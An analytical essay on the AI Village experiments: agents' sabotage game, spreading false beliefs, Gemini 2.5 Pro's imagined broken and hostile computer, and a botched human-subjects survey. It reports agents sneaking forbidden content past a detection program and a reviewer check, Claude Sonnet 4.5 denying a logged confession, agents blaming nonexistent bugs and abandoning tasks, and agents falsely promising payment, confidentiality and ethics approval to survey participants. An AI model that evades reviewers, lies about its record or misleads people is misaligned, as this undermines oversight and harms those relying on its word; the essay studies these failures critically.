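Tekofsky published the results in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* on 25 March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each got an egg reference into the game undetected, both after earlier failures. The group caught four other saboteurs: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled a 1, so the game did not test how well they could deceive the others.

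Tekofsky's count of undetected eggs may be one too low. On 6 March, Opus 4.5 (Claude Code) revealed that it had added a cockatrice, a mythical creature it chose because cockatrices lay eggs. AI Digest quotes the announcement and reports that the agent then removed the creature, although the rules said to leave old eggs in. Tekofsky may have counted only the eggs that stayed.

The agents' technical defences worked fairly well. They wrote a program that searched new code for forbidden words, and they required two reviewers for each change. The program quickly caught Claude Opus 4.5's omelette, and the defences stopped all six of Claude Opus 4.6's references on 12 March. The next day Opus 4.6 drew an egg shape using only numbers in the game's styling code, which the program couldn't recognise. The other agents repeatedly announced a "perfect defense" while the egg was in the game, because they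 took the absence of forbidden words as proof that there was no egg.

### The denied confession and two bad votes

The agents did worse when they had to judge one another. In a progress update in the group chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it had rolled a 1 and was a saboteur. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed at once. Sonnet denied revealing anything. When Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

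Kozobarich reports that this worked. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt that it existed. The agent that had spotted the confession apologised for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day the group had lost confidence in a correct record.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have denied the confession as a tactic, since the rules told saboteurs to hide their role, or it may have sincerely confused its notes with what it had posted. Kozobarich's account doesn't settle which. The other agents' reaction is more revealing. They had the timestamped message and knew that a saboteur had every reason to lie, but they still gave the denial about as much weight as the log.

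GPT-5 was never a saboteur during the game, yet it fared worse on much weaker evidence. It had technical problems on the first day and wrote little, which made the others suspicious. By the second day DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and searched one of GPT-5's scripts for proof. The code contained no reference to an egg, but its indentation was irregular. DeepSeek assigned the letters E and G to the spacing and got EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, which it took for a hidden signature. All the other agents voted GPT-5 out, and GPT-5 apologised.

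The supposed signature is worthless as evidence. A string of 14 letters, each equally likely to be E or G, would contain "EGG" about 90% of the time. DeepSeek was also free to choose which script to read and how to turn spaces into letters. If Tekofsky's second day is 6 March, a real saboteur was at work that day, and no one detected its cockatrice.

The group also voted out Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day a staff member explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but decided to let their vote stand, and one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The exclusion lasted only for the day under the rules, so the decision may have changed little in the game. But the memory entry could last much longer, and an agent reading it in a later session would see the accusation without the staff member's explanation.

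In all these cases, the agents treated agreement as evidence even when it came from a single source, much as the 2026 fundraisers did with their copied totals. The game made this worse by rewarding suspicion, so agents would probably accuse one another less often in ordinary work. But the contact list spread without any such incentive.

### A controlled test of false group memory

The Village can't show how often a group talks an agent out of something it knows. Xu, An and colleagues (2026) measured this in 13 models in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*. They named the problem after the Mandela effect, many people's false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

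They took 4,838 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and had a language model pick the most plausible wrong answer to each. The agent under test answered alone, then read a discussion in which other agents supported the wrong answer, and answered again. In one version the other agents were ordinary peers who agreed with one another. In another they had five assigned roles: one proposed the error, one added invented details, one stressed that everybody agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in.

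The researchers also varied the agent's memory. In the short-term version, the agent answered with access to the whole discussion. In the long-term version, it condensed the discussion into a summary of conclusions and then answered using only that summary, much as a Village agent works from its memory file. For each condition, they calculated the reality shift rate, the share of questions that the agent had answered correctly alone but got wrong after the discussion.

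The table gives results from Xu and colleagues for six of the models.

| Model | Wrong answers alone | Shifted by peers, short-term | Shifted by peers, long-term | Shifted by assigned roles, short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 40.3% | 34.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
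| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

Every model gave up some correct answers. Stronger models often resisted better, but larger ones didn't always, and the largest Qwen3 model was slightly more vulnerable overall than the smallest. The effect grew with the number of peers, up to about seven. With assigned roles, the effect peaked at six agents and then fell, perhaps because so much coordinated agreement looked suspicious.

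GPT-5 mostly returned to the right answer when it had only its summary of the peers' discussion. The paper also claims that GPT-5 recovered after the discussion with assigned roles, with a shift rate of 1.67%, but this doesn't fit the paper's other numbers. Working alone, GPT-5 got 17.63% of the questions wrong. If it lost only 1.67% of its correct answers, it could have got at most about 19% wrong, yet the paper reports 39.33%. Most of the other models' results for this condition have the same problem, so the table omits the condition.

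The percentages don't carry over directly to the Village. In the experiment, the other agents deliberately pushed a falsehood, and the tested agent could rely only on what it already knew. The Village agents could open files and read logs, which should have made them harder to mislead. But Claude Opus 4 couldn't have worked out from general knowledge whether o3 had a mailing list. GPT-5 could recover in the experiment because it still knew the right answer, while a Village agent with a false note about a private file may have nothing to correct it with.

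### What would have stopped these errors

The contact list would probably not have survived if one agent had asked o3 who collected the names and where, and had refused to save the list before opening it or at least marked it as unverified. Agents could also have traced the list to o3's unsupported claim with the history search they now have.

How humans phrase a correction may matter too. Viewers told the agents that the list did not exist. Binksmith also explained why the agents all remembered something false, which gave them a reason to distrust their notes. We can't tell whether his explanation, his authority or the approaching event made the difference.

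In the sabotage game, the agents needed a rule that an exact message from the log should be trusted over anyone's memory of it, especially the accused agent's. DeepSeek could have tested its decoding on other agents' scripts, where "EGG" would soon have turned up too. Secret votes before the discussion would have shown how many agents had found their own evidence. After the staff's explanation, the agents needed to correct their memory files as well as acknowledge the mistake in the chat.

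Xu and colleagues tested a similar remedy. When they told GPT-4o to settle on its own answer before considering the group's, the short-term shift caused by peers fell from 46.0% to 17.8%. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist false stories, which cut its shift in the discussion with assigned roles from 99.5% to 18.2%. But the trained model also rejected good advice, and abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers even when the group supported them. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training reduced that share to 1.1%, while the shift towards false stories rose only to 21.5%. An agent trained only to distrust others could make the gaslighting problem worse, because it would also dismiss true corrections from staff.

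### Whether later models still do this

AI Digest removed o3 after months of such inventions, and Tekofsky reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had not shown the same habit of hallucinating resources. Agents from late 2025 also tended to be more truthful generally. But agents don't get better at rejecting each other's inventions just because there are fewer of them. The vote against GPT-5 came a month after her report, and models much newer than o3 joined in.

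In August 2026, this also happened outside a game of deception. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reconstructs the case from the Village's recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana, the play money of the prediction market site Manifold, and its creditor wanted it back. Claude Opus 4.5 passed messages between Opus 4.6 and Manifold users. Opus 4.5 told a user called aydi that Opus 4.6 had been asked to send all its mana to the creditor. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told two other users but forgot to tell aydi.

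The next day Opus 4.5 read its conversation with aydi, didn't remember writing those messages, and suspected that somebody had hacked or impersonated it. GLM-5.2, the agent responsible for the others' wellbeing that week, had already been labelling messages about the loan as a coordinated pressure campaign, so it accepted the suspected impersonation as another example of it. Someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account the day before, which made the theory more plausible than o3's list had been. Three of the agents then drafted a post that stated the impersonation as fact.

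floomf2653 also argues that GLM-5.2's warnings led Opus 4.6 to refuse to repay the loan. The timing supports this. Within about half an hour of a warning about a three-party campaign, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure over the loan. The hack alone might have had the same effect, though, and the account comes from a single observer who allows that some of the timestamps are approximate. The mistake about the impersonation is easier to establish, because the recordings show Opus 4.5 sending the messages that it later took for someone else's.

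## An agent that believed its computer was broken

The belief in the 93 contacts started with one agent's invention and spread to the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that joined the Village on 24 April 2025, came to believe that its computer was broken, mostly because it clicked in the wrong places. When a button did nothing, it tended to conclude that the software was faulty and wrote that down. It kept doing this for more than a year, and by June 2026 it believed that an intelligent enemy was attacking its computer.

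### A T-shirt shop and a plea for help

Gemini was already having trouble with its computer during a holiday in June 2025. According to AI Digest's public timeline, it accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support, and Twitter suspended its account. It then spent three days working through the Firefox browser's source code to solve a problem with the interface. It eventually found a fix, according to the timeline, so that problem may have been real.

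In the merchandise contest that followed, each agent had to open an online shop and try to make the most profit. Gemini 2.5 Pro's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is the agent's own account of the contest, with corrections from AI Digest's editors. Gemini chose the printing service Printful and blamed Firefox's password manager for blocking the sign-up form, but the editors say the password manager was not the cause. Gemini later complained that the "Publish" button did not respond and that a drawing program called XPaint opened whenever it tried to proceed. A stray click on XPaint's icon would explain this better than a fault in Printful's website. The editors attribute most of the "bugs" to misclicks and wrongly filled fields, but they confirm that Gemini's terminal did have a fault at one point, which probably made the imaginary faults easier to believe.

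On 9 July Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph, a site where anyone can post an article without verifying an email address. It had emailed the Village helpdesk earlier but ignored the reply. The next day two administrators, Zak and Larissa, stepped in. Zak found that Gemini was misusing the helper that returns a button's position, and so kept clicking on the wrong things. Gemini's computer also got a full restart, which made the lesson less clear, because an agent that thinks its machine is broken can credit the restart for any improvement. In its account Gemini calls the diagnosis humbling, but then blames "more bugs on other platforms" for its next difficulties.

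Sources disagree on how much of the contest Gemini lost this way. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Gemini never listed a single product, while Tekofsky writes that the failure lasted most of two weeks. The editors of Gemini's account report that its Printful shop was up 13 days before the end and that it uploaded the T-shirt five days before the end. By those figures, the shop had existed for about a week when Gemini published its plea, and the T-shirt went up around the day the administrators stepped in. These dates fit Tekofsky's version and rule out the summary's. Binksmith checked the Printful accounts and announced in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) that Gemini had four orders and a profit of $22. Gemini reacted with shock because it had thought nobody was buying.

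The day after the results, Gemini wrote to the helpdesk about another "critical" problem, a "Continue" button that did not work. A viewer called paleink pointed out that Gemini was trying to sell shirts for less than Printful charged to make them. Gemini was right that the button did nothing but wrong about why, and it would have repeated the wrong explanation in its next report.

### From a misclick to a settled fact

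Suppose an agent clicks slightly to the left of a button and the page stays the same. The screenshot would look identical if the button were broken, and the agent writes in its memory file that the button is unresponsive. The next session's prompt includes this note but not the coordinates of the click. When another click fails, the note makes a second fault seem more plausible than a second missed click, so the agent records another fault. Tekofsky describes this happening to Gemini during the contest, when the errors it had logged led it to treat its next misclick as a system bug.

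The notes then give a misleading rate of software faults. Suppose an agent has 20 failed clicks, only one of them caused by a real fault, and it records all 20 as faults. The true rate is 5%, but the rate in its memory file is 100%. Even a perfectly rational reader of that file would blame the software next time. Better reasoning won't help much at this stage because the data is wrong. The agent needs to go back to the action logs or test the button another way.

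A caveat in the note could prevent this if the agent kept it through every rewrite. As a hypothetical example, if each consolidation independently has a 0.95 probability of keeping the words "or I may have misclicked", the probability that they remain falls below half after 14 consolidations and to about 0.21 (0.95^30) after 30. An agent that started with ten such caveats would then have about two left on average.

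In the Village's current design, old caveats can be lost only during the occasional rewrites of the whole file. The probability of 0.95 is a guess, and a careful agent could do better or restore a lost caveat after checking. But the same arithmetic applies to a correction from staff, because later rewrites can also drop a line like "These were my own misclicks" from the memory file, while new misclicks keep producing new bug reports.

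*The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, a February 2026 guest post by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes an odder bug report. Gemini imagined a chat icon on its toolbar, clicked where it thought the icon was, and opened the calculator. Instead of checking the toolbar again, it reported a "chat-to-calculator bug". It also imagined receiving messages through this interface while it used the real chat to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them.

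### The other agents join in

Other agents also mistook their own errors for bugs. During the merchandise contest, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that seemed broken, until paleink noticed the shop's name was too long. During the next goal, several agents struggled with misclicks that they took for bugs, according to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*. So the other agents already had this habit to some degree, and Gemini gave them a theory and a shared vocabulary for it.

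In the last week of August 2025, the agents could do whatever they liked, and Gemini chose to document "platform instabilities". AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes its elaborate "State of the Platform" reports and how other agents helped to classify the problems and collect evidence. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.1 declared 13 Sudoku puzzles in a row impossible, the first because it saw two sevens in one column. One puzzle might have been faulty, but 13 in a row suggests that the agent was misreading the grid or entering numbers incorrectly. It nevertheless recorded a "100% failure rate" for the website.

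At the end of the week, o3 shared links to two screenshots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could open them, but four other agents couldn't. The group called this "undeniable evidence of non-deterministic platform failure". When one account can open a file and others can't, the sharing settings are usually wrong, and o3 had already spent an hour struggling with permissions for those files.

The same thing happened in the debates that began on 1 September. On the third day Binksmith reminded the agents that almost all their earlier "bugs" had been misclicks or misunderstandings, so they should have "a very strong prior on operator error", meaning they should assume the mistake was theirs unless they had good evidence otherwise. By the last two days they had stopped debating and were testing and cataloguing bugs. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* reports that the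 agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested. They carried on even after Claude Opus 4.1 remarked that this "strongly validates" Binksmith's view.

The 48% supports him less strongly than Claude Opus 4.1 claimed. A real fault can come and go, so some of the bugs that failed to reappear may have been genuine. The other 52% may include many agent mistakes, because an agent that misses the same button twice has reproduced its own error. The agents also chose which bugs to test and ran the tests themselves. To tell real faults from the agents' mistakes, someone else would have to repeat the same steps with accurate clicks.

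Gemini tried repeatedly that week to send the staff its report on the platform. When it failed, probably through its own errors again, it counted the failure as further proof that the platform was broken. The agents still trusted Binksmith enough that week to check a suspicious email with him before acting on it, and they rejected its instructions. But they did not defer to him about what was happening on their own screens, which they had documented in pages of notes that contradicted him.

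Tekofsky reports that Gemini's claims led other agents to doubt their computers. Kozobarich and Horwitz add that the Claudes gave up tasks they could have done, because their colleagues had convinced them that the environment was broken. They watched the Village for many hours but call their account far from rigorous, and they don't say how many tasks were abandoned. It is easier to establish that the agents lost working time than that they lost confidence, since they spent most of two debating days on bugs.

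### A week of therapy

From 29 September to 3 October 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to help one another overcome their recurring issues. Each agent named a habit that got it stuck and a sentence that others could use to interrupt that habit. AI Digest's *Give each other therapy* records some accurate self-diagnoses. o3 admitted that it reflexively blamed platform bugs before trying simpler checks, and Gemini admitted that it focused on diagnosing the platform when it could have looked for a workaround.

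Prompts from other agents interrupted some loops. Over 17 minutes, Gemini posted 11 identical messages about waiting for GPT-5. It stopped after Claude Opus 4.1 asked what simple action it could take instead. Grok 4 pressed Enter more than 20 times before it accepted advice to click a button, then fell into similar loops dozens of times over the following days. The agents also agreed on a "2-action rule" of trying something else if the same action failed twice with the same result.

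This is a sensible rule for saving time, but it doesn't establish why the action failed. An agent can give up on a button after two misses, switch to another website and still record that the first site was broken. In the week's most celebrated result, Gemini, which had been flooding the chat, stayed silent for more than 175 minutes on the last day, apart from occasional announcements that it was waiting silently. The other agents had fewer interruptions, but the silence isn't evidence of what Gemini believed either.

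Some of the week's obstacles also look real, or at least hard to blame on careless clicking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 joined the Village that week and spent over 140 minutes failing to type into a shared document, then found that typing worked in new documents. Several agents corrupted another shared document by editing it at the same time, which Gemini correctly called a coordination problem. So the agents couldn't just reverse their rule and blame themselves for everything.

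On the next working day Binksmith gave them a new goal and asked them not to track or report bugs, which he said "are not real". AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) shows that Gemini struggled that week with Gmail's window for selecting contacts and thought the interface was faulty. Later it tested demo versions of four collaboration tools and found critical bugs in all of them.

### Corrections that did not last

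By December Gemini 2.5 Pro had an "Atlas of Friction", a catalogue with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model, was building a similar one. On 9 December Binksmith told the agents again that most unexpected behaviour came from their own wrong inputs, and that the two Gemini models were "particularly prone" to misreading such behaviour. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro then admitted that its entire atlas rested on misinterpretations.

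Kozobarich and Horwitz found the entry that Gemini then wrote in its memory. In it, Gemini called the event "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation" and described its old vocabulary as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". The content was right, but Gemini had again told a grand story and given it a special name, and the entry offered little practical guidance for the next failed click. A plainer entry might have helped more, such as one telling Gemini to check the coordinates after a failure, then try a different method, and only then suspect the software.

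Gemini spent the next two and a half days trying to receive one file. Some of the obstacles were real, such as a download program that was not installed. It eventually assembled the file from 24 pieces that Gemini 3 Pro posted in the chat. On the last day of a later chess tournament, Gemini reported "game-breaking bugs", and the staff told it to do its best with workarounds. It accused them of not taking the report seriously and quit.

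Gemini 3 Pro instead responded to Binksmith's correction by asking for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz treat this as a refusal to take his word, but it was also a good test, and the bugs did not appear. Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own careful testing, without mentioning Binksmith. It kept the right conclusion but was too confident in its own way of reaching it.

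The two observers also raise the possibility that Gemini 2.5 Pro knew it was misclicking. Its published chain of thought had begun to describe problems as simple slips, in a relaxed tone and often with the phrase "easy peasy", while Gemini still complained of persecution in its chat messages and memory. The most likely explanation, which the observers also favour, is that a separate model was summarising Gemini's reasoning in its own tone. If so, the relaxed passages are poor evidence of what Gemini believed, and little reason remains to think it made false reports deliberately.

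### The hostile adversary and the nine-minute recovery

In 2026 Gemini went from believing its computer was faulty to believing it was hostile. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary operating through the system. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) counts 58 attacks on its environment that Gemini logged in June, when the agents were playing old text adventures. Gemini then tried to publish the manifesto through Hyphanet, a network designed to resist censorship, and decided that the adversary was blocking the installation.

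On 22 June Tekofsky asked every other agent to help. She gave them remote access to Gemini's computer and told them to stay true to what they thought was logical and real. At first Gemini wanted help getting past the blockade it believed in. It had successfully searched the web for a program to control its firewall, which was evidence against a network blockade. But Gemini, which already took failed actions as support for its theory, took this success as support too. It concluded that the enemy was filtering by keyword and that it had found a phrase the filter missed.

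Some of the helpers told Gemini that the adversary was imaginary, and others suggested a game to distract it. Gemini 3.1 Pro took over the computer without asking. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that they were all crowding Gemini and proposed that they wait for an answer. The most useful advice was to leave the firewall alone and run two checks. The first used a command called curl to fetch a web page, which worked. The second simulated installing some software and reported no errors. The simulation is weak evidence about the network, because it can work from package lists already on the machine. But the agents also pointed out that the blocked connections Gemini had seen were normal firewall behaviour, and soon afterwards the Hyphanet installer downloaded at over 8 megabytes a second.

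Gemini formally retracted its "hostile adversary" framework. AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, published on 3 July 2026, reports that the recovery took nine minutes. The team judged the recovery by reading Gemini's memory file, which contained the full correction at the end of the day and a week later. Gemini also began to accept the Village's goals again, but it was no better at them than before. It still misclicked, and it went back to blaming bugs for its difficulties.

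A week was also too short to tell whether the correction would last. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile with a model-written history that runs to late November 2026, reports that the retraction "didn't hold for long". That autumn, Gemini twice panicked that all its code repositories had vanished because it had misread the output of a command that lists them. It also reported that a website's search and filters were "completely broken", then conceded that its test was flawed. According to the profile, Gemini's trouble with typing and browsers was real, but it blamed the tool before checking. Gemini usually retracted a claim when someone showed it the logs, which it could have checked first.

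The June intervention combined a new goal for Gemini, contradiction from 15 agents, outside control of its computer and two test results, so we can't tell which of them worked. The tests are the most plausible cause, since Gemini cited them in its retraction. Staff had been telling it for a year that it was misclicking, but Gemini could accept a general statement about past errors and still treat the next one as an exception. A web page that loads through a supposed blockade is much harder to explain away, though Gemini had explained away the search shortly before.

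In summer 2026 AI Digest also published a guest post whose title calls Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Village "a Natural Case Study of Compounding Misalignment". "Compounding" fits because each recorded fault made the next more believable. "Misalignment" usually means that an AI pursues aims its developers or users don't want, and Gemini did abandon its assigned goal and try to dismantle its firewall. But it did so to defend itself against an attacker it believed was real, and it returned to the Village's goals once it gave up that belief. The mistaken belief is enough to explain this behaviour, without assuming a lasting change in Gemini's goals.

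### The model or its memory

Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would develop the same pattern, or whether the pattern depended on what this copy had written down. The best evidence that it is a trait of the model family comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which had its own memory file and still helped build a catalogue of imaginary faults. Binksmith singled out the same two models after many hours of observing the agents. But Gemini 3 Pro wasn't an independent test, because it joined a Village where Gemini 2.5 Pro had been talking about bugs for months. Accounts of the agent's temperament also differ. Tekofsky describes an agent that persists through setbacks without distress, while Kozobarich and Horwitz describe one that sees its environment as an enemy.

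Gemini's memory explains the details better than the model itself does. A fresh copy of Gemini would be unlikely to start out with a Toast Blockade or a manifesto, and Gemini stopped believing in an adversary after the other agents got it to test the belief and the result went into its notes. But the tendency to blame the software came back after each correction, in December 2025 and again after June 2026, even when Gemini's memory file contained an explicit retraction. This suggests that the misclicks and the first explanations for them came from the model, and that those explanations grew into a theory because they were saved in the memory file.

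The two causes are hard to separate because the model writes its own memory. In the Thing of Things interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says that agents in the Village can develop a persona through what they choose to keep in memory, on top of the character each model already has. A small tendency to dramatise could grow this way, because each dramatic note becomes part of the next prompt.

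Task pressure may also contribute. In *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, the Village team observes that Gemini 2.5 Pro generally has trouble when it tries to perform tasks. From July 2026 it spent months writing serial novels and thousands of poems, with Claude Opus 4.8 as its publisher. Its reports of broken search and filters came after it had moved to an engineering project. But writing also requires fewer accurate clicks than testing a website, so the timing doesn't show whether the reports came from pressure or clumsiness.

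Swapping the memory files would be a more direct test. AI Digest could run several copies each of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model, giving some copies of each an empty file and others Gemini's old one. Every copy would use a website with a few deliberately planted faults. The researchers could count how often each agent blamed the software for its own misclicks, and how often it blamed itself for a real fault. If Claude with Gemini's notes reported imaginary bugs and Gemini with an empty file did not, memory would be the main cause.

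## A human-subjects study without its experimental condition

On 8 September 2025, AI Digest gave the agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The agents wanted to find out what makes people trust an AI's recommendations, and they got 39 people to fill in a survey. On the last day, they discovered that the survey had not put anyone in an experimental condition.

A condition is one version of whatever the experimenter varies. To learn whether a friendly AI earns more trust than a formal one, for example, researchers show some people the friendly version and others the formal one, then compare how much each group trusts the AI. A survey without conditions can record how much people trust an AI, but it can't show what changes that trust.

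### The plan and the cuts

The six agents were GPT-5, o3, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1. In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky describes how GPT-5 collected ideas from Gemini and Claude Opus 4.1 and turned them into a plan. She suggests that the others agreed mainly because GPT-5 had written the most.

Claude Opus 4.1 then made the plan much bigger. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a day-by-day summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes a design with three factors, two with three versions and one with two, which gives 18 conditions. Five scenarios for each condition make 90 pieces of material, which is probably what Tekofsky's figure of 90 experimental conditions refers to. Opus 4.1 calculated that the study needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. Such a design mostly compares larger groups than single conditions. Each version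 of a three-version factor would have had 42 people, and each version of the two-version factor 63.

The agents could not carry this out because they had neither bodies nor a budget, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was describing rooms and time slots for in-person sessions. On 11 September, after the agents had spent four days planning, Zak, a staff member, told them to stop documenting bugs, keep to what they could do with a computer and the internet, and start running the study.

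The agents lost the experimental condition when they rebuilt the study as an online form. Three of them made Google Forms that their teammates couldn't open, so Claude Opus 4.1 switched to the survey site Typeform. The agents had meant to sort people into conditions by the last digit of their birth year. Claude's survey collected that digit, but Claude never built the step that would use it to assign conditions.

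Tekofsky's explanation is that the agents lost track of their goal while cutting the plan down, and merged the recruitment form with the experiment. This fits the earlier plan, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had drafted a pre-screening questionnaire that people were supposed to fill in before the experiment. Once the agents dropped the sessions, they still had the questionnaire, and it looked enough like a study for them to carry on.

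The birth-year digit would have been a poor way to assign people in any case. Ten digits can't cover 18 conditions. Most respondents were also between 25 and 34, where each digit corresponds to roughly one year of age, so any difference between conditions could have been due to age. A random number would have avoided both problems.

### Why the later steps looked sensible

After the rebuild, each task followed reasonably from the one before. Gemini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 tested the new survey by filling it in. Typeform's free plan allowed only ten responses, so on 15 September Zak paid for an upgrade to 1,000. The agents spent most of their remaining time looking for participants.

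The test was the best chance to catch the mistake, because it produced the same kind of data as the real study would. The form passed the much easier check that people could submit it. Claude Opus 4.1 analysed the three trial responses and worried that the sample was biased, because all three "participants" were young and preferred not to state their gender. If it had tried the planned analysis on those responses, it would have needed to know which condition each person was in and found that this wasn't recorded.

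The agents then began recruiting participants, so they had a number to pursue. They tried Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn and Hacker News, but suspended accounts, failed logins and bot-detection tests kept them out. Claude Opus 4.1 emailed more than 25 professors at American universities and got almost no response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a larger email campaign, mostly to addresses it had made up, and then posted on Twitter. Tekofsky credits these two efforts with the 39 responses, and notes that staff had reminded the agents that they could use email and Twitter.

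The agents had planned for 126 responses, so they saw 39 as a shortfall. Claude had calculated the target for a comparison between groups, but the study had no groups to compare. Reaching 126 would have made the survey's averages more precise without helping the agents learn what affects trust.

On 19 September Claude Opus 4.1 exported the data and found the conditions missing. Gemini correctly recorded this in the final report as an "unrecoverable data collection error". The agents could still have sorted people by birth-year digit afterwards, but everyone had seen the same survey.

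Tekofsky concludes that the agents could design a good experiment but could only carry out a bad one. She blames a lack of situational awareness, meaning that the agents didn't plan around their own abilities. That explains the imaginary rooms better than the missing condition, because the agents could easily have run a survey with two versions. The staff who read the agents' plans and paid for the survey seem to have missed the problem too, since no published account mentions anyone raising it before the last day. Tekofsky points out that students often make similar mistakes in their first experiments.

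### Promises to the participants

Staff did notice that the agents' materials promised participants payment, confidentiality and ethics board approval, none of which the agents could provide. AI Digest sent three messages to keep the agents from misleading people. On 16 September Zak pointed out that the Village is public, so the agents couldn't keep answers confidential. The agents removed the promise and added a warning that anyone could view the responses.

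GPT-5 had separately built a survey on another site, Tally. Tekofsky thinks it made much more sense than Claude's, but it also promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board. GPT-5 never showed it to any participants or other agents.

Consent forms in real studies normally include lines about payment and ethics approval, so the agents had probably learned to expect them there. They didn't check whether the lines were true of their own study. For participants, this was more serious than the missing condition, because a person who answers frankly after a false promise of confidentiality can't take the answers back, while a useless survey only wastes a few minutes.

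### Goals without a scoreboard

Kozobarich sees cases like this one as examples of a general problem. Complex, open-ended goals often have no clear measure of success, so agents make up their own signals of completion, which are often the wrong ones. In the study, the signals were a working form and a count of responses. Both were easy to check, but neither showed whether the agents were running an experiment.

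Repeating the goal doesn't solve this. The Village's current prompt reminds agents of their goal at every step, but "design, run and write up a human subjects experiment" lists activities, and the agents were busy with all of them. They would have needed a reminder of the question they were trying to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later described the pattern as agents drifting toward "locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent".

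A month before the study, the same thing happened on a larger scale. During a three-day holiday in August 2025, AI Digest told the agents that they would soon be able to ask people to do things in the physical world, and asked for ideas. The agents considered a scavenger hunt, then settled on the One Photo Challenge, in which people would each send in a single photo. AI Digest reported that by the second day the project had become a "Global Data Mosaic" that also collected temperature, noise and air quality readings. Kozobarich lists time capsules buried around the world, a story chain across continents and an activation that followed the sun through 24 time zones. She says that the agents called one another's additions "brilliant" and that the project outgrew itself within five minutes.

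Each addition had a reason. Photos from many places need locations, locations need a database, and a database is more useful with a dashboard. But the agents built the dashboards and processing scripts before they had a form that anyone could use. For two days only o3 could open the form. Zak then found the right link, but most of the agents couldn't type in the form. They had announced a launch for 20 August, but the next goal began on the 18th. Meanwhile, Gemini had achieved most of what the original photo idea required with one message, which asked for a photo of someone's surroundings and received a picture of a garden.

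Kozobarich reports a similar result outside the Village. The political scientist Andy Hall asked agents to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy. They warned one another about this but kept doing it. The 2026 fundraisers similarly kept adding verification files at the expense of their goal.

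Spreadsheets served the same purpose for the OpenAI agents. When AI Digest asked the Village to design a benchmark and take it, the agents wrote documents for two weeks until staff told them to start the tests. o3 then put itself in charge of the results table and, Tekofsky found, logged everyone's progress instead of doing the tasks. In the gaming week after the holiday, o3 spent its time searching for a lost spreadsheet. GPT-5 made its own spreadsheet to track who was winning but only formatted the header rows, according to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* (March 2026). An agent can keep making visible progress in a spreadsheet for weeks because there is always another cell to fill in.

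### Stopping early

Agents also stopped too soon. Some declared a task finished without checking whether the result was good. Others stopped because a teammate said it was finishing for the day. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose sessions were short and technically broken, quit 80 minutes early.

AI Digest added the automatic nudge because of this habit, and Kozobarich reports that it got Claude Sonnet 4.5 working again only when repeated. But the nudge addresses inactivity, and the agents in the human-subjects study were rarely inactive. An agent that is working on a spreadsheet instead of its goal can comply with the nudge by opening the spreadsheet, without returning to the goal.

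### Cases where the agents had a score

Clear scores also caused problems. In December 2025 the agents held a chess tournament on the website Lichess. Tekofsky reports that the only checkmate wins came from agents that used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to choose their moves. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the tournament that way.

It is less clear that this broke a rule. Lichess bans players who use computer assistance, but AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* reports that Binksmith let the agents play as long as they only faced one another. It doesn't mention a separate ban on chess programs. The agents also had a practical reason to automate, because they kept misclicking on the board. Most of them eventually sent their moves as text commands, and letting a program pick those moves takes only a little more code. The summary, again written by a language model,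 describes DeepSeek's automated player as a real achievement but leaves out Stockfish, so a reader who relied on it would think DeepSeek chose its own moves.

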